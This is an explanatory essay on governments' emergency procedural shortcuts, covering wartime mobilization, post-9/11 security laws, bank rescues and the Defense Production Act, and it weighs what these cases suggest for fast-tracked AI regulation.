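# Emergency Shortcuts in War, Terrorism, Bank Rescues and COVID-19, and What They Predict for AI

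## What is a speed-justified shortcut, and how can past emergencies test it?

A government takes a speed-justified shortcut when it departs from the ordinary procedure for making or reviewing public decisions and defends doing so by the need to act fast. Ordinary procedure in a democracy takes time by design. A legislature debates a bill in stages, committees and outside groups comment on it, and courts may later review what officials do under it. With a shortcut, a parliament may pass the bill in a day, hand the decision to ministers, or prevent courts from reviewing the decision. Governments have taken such shortcuts in wars, after terrorist attacks, in banking crises and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

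Some people now want the same for artificial intelligence. They argue that AI moves too fast for ordinary democratic procedure, so governments must act first and deliberate later. In *The 30-Day problem*, an essay for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Enow asks whether democracies can keep pace with AI without weakening their own oversight. Past emergencies can help answer that question, but only in part.

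### The argument in four premises

The case for shortcuts on AI needs four premises:

1. Serious harm is near.
2. Ordinary procedure is too slow to prevent that harm.
3. Delay costs more than the errors of haste.
4. Legislatures and courts can take the power back afterwards.

The first premise, that AI is about to do serious harm, depends on what the models can do and who controls them. History bears on it only indirectly, by showing how frightened people judge danger. Just Security's *Emergency Powers in the Time of Coronavirus…and Beyond*, a legal essay from the first months of the pandemic, describes how people demand action against a threat that seems catastrophic, uncontrollable and new, regardless of its probability. AI fits that description about as well as a new virus did. This is a reason to check claims of danger carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

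The second premise is about timing, so history can test it. In the UK, the usual gaps between a bill's stages add up to about four weeks in the House of Commons and six in the House of Lords, based on the timetable in the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*. Ten weeks is far too long in a bank run, but it may hardly matter for a danger that builds over years. The real wait can be longer. Kenneth Baker, a former home secretary, told the inquiry behind the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) that when a problem arose in spring or early summer, ministers had to choose between legislating at once and waiting nearly a year. Tech Policy Press' *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* disputes the premise by blaming the failure to govern AI on decades of damage to democratic institutions rather than the speed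 of the technology, in which case a shortcut would address the wrong cause.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who called AI a national emergency in December 2026, stated the third premise as "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). This assumes that acting quickly is safer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, argues against early legislation because forecasts of technology are unreliable and early laws have hidden harms, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture (an industry gaining control of its own regulator). The article favors letting the law develop through court decisions. Neither side can show by argument alone whether acting early or waiting does more harm, so it is important to examine what hasty action did in past emergencies.

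Much of the public's tolerance depends on the fourth premise. Just Security observes that people accept harsh measures more easily when they believe the measures are temporary, but that governments rarely scale them back in full. (The ratchet effect is a stronger claim, that government power never returns to its earlier level after a crisis.) Only someone who expects AI to kill everyone could give up this premise and still want the shortcut, because a permanent loss of oversight would seem minor by comparison.

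One can also accept much of the first three premises and reject the conclusion. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently later. The Institute for Law & AI says this means quickly creating institutions, information channels and legal authorities. If this work starts only once the risks and benefits are unmistakable, Winter and Bullock warn, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". On this view, procedure is too slow mainly for governments that start late. Similarly, the law professor David Miers told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that ministers should not fast-track a bill on a problem that was predictable or that someone had already flagged. If the dangers of AI are real, governments have had years of warning about them.

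### Five kinds of shortcut

Governments can cut procedure in at least five places.

| Kind | What the government skips | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track legislation | Time for debate, committee scrutiny and consultation | The UK Parliament took the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020 through all its stages in one day | Institute for Government |
| Broad delegation | The legislature's say over each measure | In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree and suspend statutes | Just Security |
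| Suspended court or expert review | An outside check on legality or evidence | The Hungarian government then used its new powers to close the ordinary courts | Just Security |
| Secrecy | Public knowledge of the plan or the reasons for it | By one scholar's account, the UK Home Office drew up anti-terrorism plans in 1973 and kept them quiet until the bombings of 1974 | House of Lords Constitution Committee |
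| Old statute, new purpose | A new law altogether | In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law of 1950, to make General Motors produce ventilators | Just Security |

Fast-track legislation is the easiest kind of shortcut to count but also the easiest to misread, because bills are often fast-tracked when there is no emergency. The House of Lords Constitution Committee avoided the term "emergency legislation" for this reason. Its list of bills fast-tracked since 1974 includes one to spare the owners of holiday caravans a local tax that Parliament had imposed on them by mistake, and another to correct an anomaly over who could print statutory instruments. Bills like these passed quickly because hardly anyone objected to them, so they don't show what happens when a government hurries a law that takes away someone's liberty.

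The kinds also combine. The secret plans of 1973 contributed to the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, which the Commons passed in a day. Clive Walker, a law professor, described those plans to the House of Lords Constitution Committee. He objected to their secrecy and to ministers revealing them only when Parliament was least vigilant, but not to early preparation. The kind of preparation that Winter and Bullock want could therefore be done openly.

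Reusing an old statute requires no new bill, so the legislature never votes on the new use or sets a new expiry date for it. But reuse invites legal disputes over how broadly the old wording applies. The Civitas Institute, for example, argues that Congress did not have vetting AI models before release in mind when it passed the Defense Production Act.

### Three questions for every shortcut

One test of a shortcut is whether it achieved its aim and whether a slower route would have done so. After the Omagh bombing of August 1998, the UK government recalled Parliament, which passed the Criminal Justice (Terrorism and Conspiracy) Act in two days. The main provision, which let prosecutors rely on a senior police officer's opinion that someone belonged to a banned organisation, did not achieve its stated aim. About a decade later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales told the House of Lords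 Constitution Committee that there had been no known prosecutions there under the Act. Northern Ireland's chief prosecutor, asked about similar provisions, explained that police had never been prepared to disclose the intelligence behind an officer's opinion.

It may still have served a political aim. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary responsible for the 1974 Act, reportedly said that the best headline of his long career was "Jenkins acts". But a minister can claim that almost any law, however useless, reassured the public, so the stated aim is the fairer test.

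The slower route must be defined with as much care, because it is seldom the full timetable. Joseph Pilling, a retired senior official, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that the issue may be how far to expedite a bill, not whether to. In 2008, for example, a court ruling threatened convictions that rested on anonymous witnesses, and a new Act came into force about six weeks later. Even in that time, the government consulted the Law Society, which believed that its comments had changed the legislation.

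One test is whether the shortcut ended with the emergency. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended a presumption in favour of including one in every fast-track Act. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 would have lapsed after six months without renewal, but Parliament kept renewing it in one form or another, and in 2000 moved many of its provisions into a permanent Act.

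One test is whether anyone repurposed or abused the power. Repurposing means using it for an aim other than the one that justified it. Abuse, which is worse, means using it to silence critics, escape review or entrench officials, or exceeding its legal limits. Parliament passed the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 in response to 9/11, but in 2008 the government used its asset-freezing provisions against Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank. This was repurposing, but whether it was also abuse is arguable, because the provisions covered more than terrorism from the start, as the campaign group Liberty complained.

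An emergency power may last because it works, so its survival doesn't prove that anyone abused it. Just Security describes the view that if the old law gave the state too little power, the rule made in the crisis may strike a better balance. It then objects that fear makes a crisis a bad time to strike any balance. That is a fair objection to how the rule was made, but a legislature can address it by reviewing the rule in calmer conditions.

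When a power outlives its emergency, it matters whether anyone reexamined it. Witnesses to the House of Lords Constitution Committee disagreed about this in the case of the 1974 Act. Baker valued the annual renewal debates. Brice Dickson, a human rights lawyer, answered that the debates were short, that members of Parliament had little evidence on how the Act had worked, and that the independent reviewers never addressed whether ordinary law could do the same job. If Dickson is right, 25 years of renewals are no evidence either way about whether the Act was useful.

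### What a handful of cases can prove

Past emergencies are too few and too closely linked for us to estimate the odds that the next shortcut will work. The committee's list has more than 30 bills, but many are closer in scale to the caravan bill than to a war. The few large emergencies are not independent of one another. For example, Parliament rushed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 through in 17 days, and the campaign group JUSTICE told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that the deadline came from the government's own emergency Act of 2001. Counting the two Acts as separate failures would count much of one failure twice.

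Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened without the shortcut. In February 2008 Parliament took three days to pass the Banking (Special Provisions) Act, which allowed the government to nationalise the bank Northern Rock. Ministers feared that a longer wait might set off a further run on the bank, and Chris Bryant, then deputy leader of the Commons, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that events had proved them right. Anthony Bradley, a constitutional lawyer, asked why the Commons, which dealt with the 24-page bill in seven and a half hours, could not have come back to it the next day. Nobody can tell from the bank's later history whether an extra day would have set off a run, because Parliament did not take one.

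Occasionally one House of Parliament rushes a bill that the other considers at normal speed, which allows a rough comparison. In June 1991, after a series of dog attacks, the Commons took the Dangerous Dogs Bill in a single sitting, on a timetable that ran until 4 a.m. The Lords kept to the usual intervals between stages, and the bill still passed before the summer recess. It would have missed the recess if both Houses had moved at normal pace, so the Lords' slower timetable does not show that the Commons' rush was needless. The Dangerous Dogs Act became the standard example of a botched fast-track law, but haste cannot be the whole explanation, because one House had examined it at the ordinary speed. Baker, who introduced it, blames later amendments that weakened the compulsory destruction of dogs.

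People also remember famous failures better than quiet successes. The Law Society told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad", but its witness could name only one fast-track law, the Dangerous Dogs Act, that had turned out redundant or unworkable. Northern Ireland Office ministers had taken thirteen fast-tracked bills through Parliament since 1995, most of them to keep the peace process moving. Pilling, the office's former top official, thought they had stood up well and noted that some bills turn out faulty even after exhaustive scrutiny. Pilling was not neutral, but Dickson, a severe critic of hasty terrorism laws, also found the speed largely justified.

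Even a series of successful shortcuts can do harm that isn't visible in any single case. John Chilcot, who had held the same post before Pilling, believed that each quick bill made the next one easier to ask for, until negotiators assumed that Westminster would change the law within days. The official then in charge disputed that the standard for using fast-track bills had dropped, but not that one such bill could create an expectation of another. Secrecy also skews any count of successes and failures, because hidden failures are left out.

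Hindsight also complicates the test. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that the nationalisation of Northern Rock did not, on its face, need to happen in a day, but that what came out later about the wider economy made the hurry easier to understand. Pilling asked the committee to remember the national mood after the bombings of 1974, when a home secretary who promised a report by late 1975 would have had a miserable time. A government can act sensibly on what it knows and still be wrong, or act recklessly and succeed. A fair test of the third premise therefore has to cover how things turned out as well as what officials knew when they acted, which is all that officials deciding about AI will have to go on.

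## Did wartime mobilization need its shortcuts, and which of them stayed?

The United States in the Second World War is the best example for defenders of emergency shortcuts. Congress gave President Franklin Roosevelt sweeping powers over industry, American factories outproduced every other country's, the Allies won, and the government gave up most of its controls within two years of victory. But the government also imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, and its lawyers told the Supreme Court that there had been no time to judge them individually.

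### What Congress handed over, and how fast

Roosevelt signed the First War Powers Act on December 18, 1941, eleven days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. It let the president move functions between agencies, make contracts without the usual bidding rules, and censor mail and cables to and from foreign countries. The Second War Powers Act followed on March 27, 1942. Its most important title let him allocate any scarce material or facility as he thought "necessary or appropriate in the public interest and to promote the national defense".

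Congress made both Acts temporary. The first would last until six months after the war, and the main powers in the second until December 31, 1944, although Congress later extended those powers for a short period at a time. Congress could also end the powers in either Act early by passing a resolution that the president could not veto.

Only the first Act was clearly fast-track legislation. The second passed more than three months after Pearl Harbor, and Congress spent six months on the price-control law that Roosevelt had requested in July 1941. That law also restricted the courts. A shopkeeper on trial for overcharging could not argue that the price rule was invalid and had to challenge it in a special court instead. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1944.

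By September 1942 Roosevelt had lost patience over farm prices, which the law barely controlled. He told Congress that he would act alone if it did not act by October 1, and promised that after the war his powers would "automatically revert to the people". Congress responded by passing the Stabilization Act on October 2, so the legality of acting alone was never tested.

### How the War Production Board ran industry

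Roosevelt created the War Production Board by executive order in January 1942, under Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears. The board could forbid production, and in February it stopped the manufacture of civilian cars. It also gave military orders priority ratings, which required factories to fill higher-rated orders first. This system soon broke down because procurement officers put top ratings on so many orders that a top rating no longer guaranteed any metal.

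The board replaced it with the Controlled Materials Plan. Each quarter, officials estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminum and divided it among the Army, the Navy and other agencies, which passed shares on to their contractors. An agency could no longer order more tanks than it had steel for. The plan began in spring 1943 and took full effect that July.

Two of the board's economists, Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, had meanwhile calculated that the military's goals exceeded what the economy could produce. General Brehon Somervell, the Army's supply chief, wanted their report "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". The military scaled its goals back after a bitter argument in the fall of 1942. Even inside a command system, the program depended on people being free to challenge the military's figures.

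American factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944. Shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty ship, the standard cargo vessel, from around 240 days to around 40.

### How much of this was command?

These figures show that mobilization worked, but not that orders from Washington were the reason. Munitions output peaked in November 1943, only four months after the Controlled Materials Plan took full effect, so the plan cannot have caused most of the rise. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff argued in *The Paradox of Planning in World War II* (1996) that wartime planning gets too much credit.

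Much of the groundwork also came before Pearl Harbor. British and French orders had already expanded aircraft plants. In 1940 Congress approved a much larger navy, a peacetime draft, negotiated military contracts and fast tax write-offs for new war factories. The government's Defense Plant Corporation began building plants and leasing them to manufacturers. Congress then debated Lend-Lease, the program to supply Britain and other allies, for two months in early 1941. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Alexander Field credits the production record largely to capacity the country had by 1941. He finds that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as firms struggled with unfamiliar products and shortages.

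Historians also disagree about who deserves the credit. Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives it to businessmen such as William Knudsen of General Motors and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser, who responded to profitable contracts. Mark Wilson answers in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that the government paid for most of the new war plant, and that business leaders played this down afterwards. Robert Higgs, in the article *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), doubts the national output statistics because they rest on prices the government had set, though this objection applies less to a count of aircraft.

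Government orders were hardest to replace where a firm that stopped civilian production on its own would have lost sales to its rivals. In 1941 carmakers were reluctant to give up a booming market, and none wanted to convert its factories while the others kept selling cars. Higher prices for tanks and steel might eventually have drawn resources into war production, but they would have added to inflation. Nor could a legislature have divided up the steel supply every quarter. Ordinary procedure was therefore too slow for running the war economy, though it was fast enough for deciding who should run it and under what limits.

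Congress also kept reviewing how the executive used its powers. Senator Harry Truman's committee, created in March 1941, investigated waste and faulty equipment throughout the war. When looser contracting produced excessive profits, Congress passed a law in April 1942 that made firms renegotiate contracts and repay the excess.

### The secret project

Congress had no such oversight of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved a major effort in October 1941, fearing that Germany would get a bomb first. The project cost about $2 billion. The first money came from the president's discretionary funds, and the War Department hid most of the rest under vague headings in its budget. Members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. When Truman's committee began asking about the project's plants in 1943, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded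 Truman to drop the matter.

An open debate would have alerted Germany and Japan, so some secrecy was clearly necessary, but how much is less clear. In February 1944 Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders, who kept the secret and got the funding approved. Officials could probably have done the same in 1942. Meanwhile the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing details to Moscow, so Soviet intelligence knew more about the project than almost any member of Congress.

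The lack of outside review mattered most when the facts changed. By late 1944 an American intelligence mission had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned this, but the work continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. It is debatable whether this was repurposing, because Japan was an enemy in the same war and planners had discussed Japanese targets since 1943. But hardly anyone outside the project could ask whether the original reason for it still held.

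After the war, the War Department backed a bill to give military officers a large role in atomic energy, and the House committee in charge at first allowed only one day of hearings. Scientists protested, and Congress spent most of the next year on the subject. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put five civilian commissioners in control. It also made the wartime secrecy permanent. Under a rule that is still law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless officials decide to release it.

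### The internment of Japanese Americans

On February 19, 1942, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the secretary of war and his commanders exclude anyone they chose from military areas. The order named no ethnic group. General John DeWitt, the Army commander on the West Coast, used it to remove everyone of Japanese descent, about two-thirds of them American citizens. In March, with almost no debate, Congress made it a crime to disobey. The Army sent people first to temporary centers and then to ten inland camps, and many lost their homes, farms and businesses.

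Fred Korematsu, a welder from Oakland, refused to go. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in December 1944. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the military authorities considered the need for action great and that "time was short". Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that "leisure and deliberation seem to have been more of the essence than speed", noting that the Army had issued its first exclusion order nearly four months after Pearl Harbor and removed the last people almost eleven months after the attack.

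The claim that time was short was weaker than even Murphy knew. In the first version of his official report, DeWitt wrote that lack of time was not the reason, because he believed that nobody could tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones, however long the inquiry. War Department officials had the passage rewritten and tried to destroy copies of the original, but the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found one in the early 1980s.

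Government lawyers withheld other evidence. They knew that the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had contradicted DeWitt's stories of illegal signals to Japanese ships, and that a naval intelligence officer had recommended in a report that people be judged individually. Edward Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer, warned before an earlier case in 1943 that keeping the naval report from the Court might amount to suppressing evidence, but his superiors withheld it.

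Officials had good advice against the internment of Japanese Americans before they adopted it. In February 1942 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, advised that the demand for mass removal came mainly from public and political pressure rather than facts. Some defenders of the internment have since pointed to decoded Japanese cables about recruiting agents on the West Coast. Japan also took Singapore that February, and many officials sincerely feared raids on California. But the Army went on to clear the eastern part of the state in July and August, after the US Navy had sunk four Japanese aircraft carriers at Midway.

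A federal commission concluded in *Personal Justice Denied* (1983) that military necessity had not justified the internment. It blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction the same year. In 1988 Congress apologized and granted each survivor $20,000, more than four decades after the camps closed.

### Were individual hearings feasible?

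Murphy cited Britain, where 112 tribunals had examined about 74,000 Germans and Austrians in the first six months of the war, interned about 2,000 of them and freed some 64,000 from all special restrictions. Each tribunal heard roughly 25 cases a week. At that pace, 112 American boards would have needed about nine months to hear the cases of all the roughly 112,000 people whom the Army first removed, and less if they had left out the children. The Army did not finish the removal until almost eleven months after Pearl Harbor.

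The Justice Department was already holding individual hearings for German, Italian and Japanese nationals whom the FBI had arrested. Hawaii was much closer to Japan, and people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of its population, yet the authorities there interned fewer than 2,000 of them. Hawaii is an imperfect comparison, because the whole territory was under martial law and its economy could not have managed without so many workers. Still, the feared wave of sabotage did not happen there either.

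Hearings did not prevent mass internment in Britain. When Germany overran France and the Low Countries in May and June 1940, the government interned about 27,000 people, many of them Jewish refugees whom tribunals had just cleared. Lack of time cannot explain this policy, since the tribunals had already reviewed the refugees' cases. Ministers no longer trusted the results. On July 2 a German submarine sank the *Arandora Star*, a ship carrying internees to Canada, and more than 800 people died. Members of Parliament attacked the internments within weeks, releases began that summer, and most of the refugees were free about a year later. The US government, by contrast, kept its general exclusion order until the end of 1944.

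### What ended and what stayed

Most of the wartime controls that people noticed every day did end.

| Measure | Start | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| US gasoline rationing | 1942 | Ended in August 1945 |
| War Production Board | 1942 | Closed in November 1945 |
| US price control | 1942 | Mostly ended in November 1946; rent control lasted longer |
| US sugar rationing | 1942 | Ended in June 1947 |
| US income tax withholding | 1943 | Still in force |
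| British identity cards | 1939 | Ended in February 1952 |
| British food rationing | 1940 | Ended in July 1954 |

Truman, by then president, vetoed a weak extension of price controls in June 1946, and they lapsed for several weeks while prices jumped. Congress restored some of them, but ranchers held their cattle back from market, and the administration abandoned controls on meat in October and on nearly everything else in November. Consumer prices rose by about 18% that year. Economists can still argue that the controls ended too soon, which is the opposite of what the ratchet effect would predict.

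Income tax withholding, under which employers deduct tax from each paycheck, outlasted the war, but it was hardly a shortcut, since Congress argued over it for months in 1943 before passing it. The war had raised the number of people paying income tax from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and the Treasury needed a way to collect it. The economist Milton Friedman helped design the system at the Treasury and later regretted that it had made a much larger government possible. Withholding survived because it raised a great deal of money with little trouble, and a similar law passed in peacetime might have survived too.

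Britain's identity cards are a clearer case of an emergency power being put to new uses. Parliament introduced them in September 1939 to help with conscription, rationing and population records, and set no date by which it had to reconsider them. By 1950 dozens of government bodies were using the register, and police asked for cards routinely. In December 1950 Clarence Willcock, a London motorist, refused to show his. The High Court upheld his conviction in 1951 because Parliament had never ended the Act, but Lord Goddard, the chief justice, criticized the police for using a wartime security law for everyday purposes. A new government abolished the cards eight months later.

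### The Defense Production Act

Congress restored the power to direct industry in September 1950, when it passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War. The act's allocation clause closely follows the wording of the Second War Powers Act. The law had seven parts, or titles. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of them expire in 1953: the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit.

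The surviving titles let the president put government orders first and allocate materials (Title I), subsidize production (Title III), and gather information from firms and approve agreements among them (Title VII). Congress has renewed the Act's provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The harshest powers expired under the sunset clause within three years, but the rest have never lapsed for long.

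The Defense Production Act has remained in force, but its use has varied. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, found no apparent use of Title III from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. The Defense Department reported four active Title III projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. Presidents have used the Act to restore electricity after hurricanes, to relieve a shortage of infant formula and, in 2023, to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The administration said the money would lower fuel prices, but experts doubted it (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026).

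In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. The law's shift from supporting the Korean War to addressing fuel prices supports this claim. But Congress consented to much of the repurposing. Levin notes that it repeatedly widened the legal definition of national defense, which now covers energy production and homeland security.

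The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush relied on older statutes to give military orders priority, and Congress later authorized the Act retroactively to cover the gap. During the second lapse, in October and November 2025, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone. Work generally continued on awards that the government had already made and funded, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. Because that work continued, the 2025 lapse is weak evidence that the country could do without the Act.

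A House committee approved a reform bill, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and would keep the Act in force until September 2031. The president declares national emergencies, so the limit is looser than it sounds. The bill would also relax control over spending. Purchases and subsidies to fix a single industrial shortfall now need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million. The bill would instead require written notice to committees, and only above $100 million. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

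Congress instead extended the existing Act from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap budget law. The extension is a single sentence between provisions on overseas food aid and fees for chemical regulation (Congressional Record, 2026). The law passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, and took effect when the president signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Most of the Act will lapse on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. This was the third extension since the 2025 lapse, and none of the three lasted more than eight months. The Congressional Research Service says short extensions can give members time to consider amendments, but a one-sentence renewal inside a budget law doesn't require them to use that time.

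## What did the security laws after 9/11 achieve, and which are still in force?

Most wartime controls ended soon after the war did. The campaign against terrorism that began after al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on September 11, 2001, had no clear end. Whether its emergency laws ended depended on courts, sunset clauses and later votes, and the results varied widely.

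| Measure | What it allowed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US force authorization, 2001 | War on those behind the attacks | In force, with no end date |
| Patriot Act, Section 213, 2001 | Searching a home and telling the owner later | Permanent |
| Patriot Act, Section 215, 2001 | Collecting business records | Lapsed in March 2020 |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Section 702, 2008 | Collecting foreigners' messages from US companies without individual court orders | Expired in June 2026, but collection continues |
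| British detention without trial, 2001 | Holding foreign suspects indefinitely | Ended in March 2005 |
| French state of emergency, 2015 | House arrest and searches without a judge's approval | Ended in November 2017, but several powers are now ordinary law |

### Two laws in 45 days

On September 12, the White House sent the Senate a draft authorization for the use of military force against those responsible for the attacks. The draft also allowed force to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". According to *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008), congressional leaders cut that power because a president who had it might never need to ask Congress again. They also rejected a standing power to spend whatever the president thought necessary against terrorism. Minutes before the vote, they refused to add the words "in the United States", which would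 have expressly allowed military force at home. Both chambers passed the authorization on September 14. Representative Barbara Lee of California cast the only vote against it and called it a blank check.

The Patriot Act, a much longer law on police and surveillance powers, took until October 26 to become law. The House Judiciary Committee refused to take up the administration's draft, which would have let the attorney general detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds without court review. The committee unanimously approved its own bill, but on October 12 House leaders substituted a text closer to the Senate's, which the House passed 337–79.

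Negotiators from both chambers then settled the final version in private. It reached the House floor on October 23, the day its sponsors introduced it, while an anthrax scare was keeping members out of their offices. John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that his side had only two copies, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* (2009). James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chairman, replied in the Congressional Record that every provision had appeared in bills the House had already passed, and that a formal conference would "merely delay" powers the police needed. Members had had up to twelve days to read most of the provisions, but only hours to find out which ones were in the final bill. The House passed it 357–66 on October 24, and the Senate passed it 98–1 on October 25.

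Congress had cut the detention power heavily, so the government could hold a foreign suspect for only seven days before bringing charges or starting deportation, and the suspect could go to court. Congress also attached a sunset date, December 31, 2005, to many of the surveillance powers. When the White House negotiator objected, Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, asked whether the president would veto the bill over the sunset, and the negotiator had to say no. Vermeule concludes that urgency can weaken a president's bargaining position as well as strengthen it. Haste also brought in provisions that the administration had not proposed. *H.R. 3162* (2001), a section-by-section analysis by the House Judiciary Democratic Staff, marks several of them, including a new counterterrorism fund.

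But Congress proved weaker than a comparison of drafts with final texts suggests. The seven-day limit did not help the foreigners detained after the attacks. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2003 that the government had held 762 of them, mostly on ordinary immigration charges, and that the FBI took an average of 80 days to clear them.

### The force authorization since 2001

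The authorization's main sentence, 60 words long, lets the president use force against the nations, organizations or people he decides planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those who did. It names no enemy or country and sets no end date. Goldsmith (2026) recalls in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* that many members of Congress believed they were authorizing force only against those with an actual link to 9/11.

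President George W. Bush first used the 2001 authorization for military force to invade Afghanistan, where the Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda. Government lawyers then extended it to al-Qaeda's "associated forces", a phrase that is not in the text, though Congress used it in a 2011 law on military detention. In 2014 President Barack Obama relied on the authorization to fight Islamic State. Islamic State had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which did not exist in 2001, and had since broken with al-Qaeda, but Obama's lawyers argued that it was still the same enemy. By 2021 presidents had cited the authorization for actions in at least 22 countries, according to a Brown University study that Bomboy (2026) describes in *Looking Back*. More recent uses include strikes on Islamic State in Nigeria.

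Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations have stretched the authorization beyond any reasonable reading. Congress shares the responsibility because, as Goldsmith points out, it has quietly approved and managed the wider war by other means.

The speed of the vote achieved little. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7, more than three weeks after the vote. Congress could have used that time to add an expiry date, or to require a new vote before the president fought a new group, without delaying the invasion.

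The military results are mixed. *Obama's AUMF Legacy* (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2017) notes that after fifteen years, al-Qaeda's leader Osama bin Laden was dead and its other senior leaders of 2001 were dead, captured or in hiding, but affiliates had formed in Iraq, Yemen, Syria and Somalia. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in August 2021.

Bush also used the authorization to hold prisoners without trial at Guantánamo Bay, a US naval base in Cuba. Posner and Vermeule write in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that the courts stayed largely silent on counterterrorism policy until 2004. That year the Supreme Court ruled that the authorization permitted the detention of enemy fighters, but that an American citizen must have a chance to contest the detention before a neutral decision-maker. The Court rejected Bush's military tribunals in 2006, and in 2008 it restored the prisoners'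 right to challenge their detention in the ordinary courts. Posner and Vermeule note that the Court did not order anyone's release in either case. The base has held about 780 men, and 15 were still there in January 2025.

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been listening to some Americans' international calls without warrants. The administration claimed the force authorization allowed this. Daschle answered that the Senate had refused to add the words "in the United States" to prevent such uses of it. Most legal scholars who joined the debate also rejected the administration's claim.

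Congress repealed the separate 2002 authorization for war in Iraq in December 2025, but a bill to repeal the 2001 law has made no progress. Repealing the 2001 law would also matter less than it once did because, as Goldsmith explains, presidents have developed broad theories of their own constitutional power that do not depend on a statute. Bomboy notes that the president did not cite the 2001 law to justify military action against Iran.

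### How Section 215 became a phone database

Before 2001, the FBI could get secret court orders for records only from transport companies, hotels, storage firms and car rental firms. It also needed specific reasons to believe the records concerned a foreign agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI get orders for "any tangible things" held by anyone, provided it sought them for a terrorism or espionage investigation. The orders came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

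Public debate centered on libraries. In July 2004 Bernie Sanders, then a House member, proposed an amendment to stop the Justice Department from using the law to search library and bookstore records. It failed in a 210–210 tie after Republican leaders held the vote open for more than 20 minutes to win over dissenters (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

The government's largest use of Section 215 was to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The NSA had been doing this since October 2001 on the president's order alone. In March 2006 Congress renewed Section 215, and two months later the surveillance court secretly accepted it as the legal basis for the program. Every day, phone companies handed over records of their customers' calls, including the numbers, time and duration but not the conversation. The government argued that all the records were relevant to terrorism investigations because some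 of them might be.

An analyst could search the database for a number only if there was reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. But the search also covered that number's contacts, their contacts and a third round of contacts. If each person had 75 new contacts, the third round would reach 421,875 numbers. The NSA broke even these rules. In 2009 the surveillance court learned that the agency checked incoming records each day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard of reasonable suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively".

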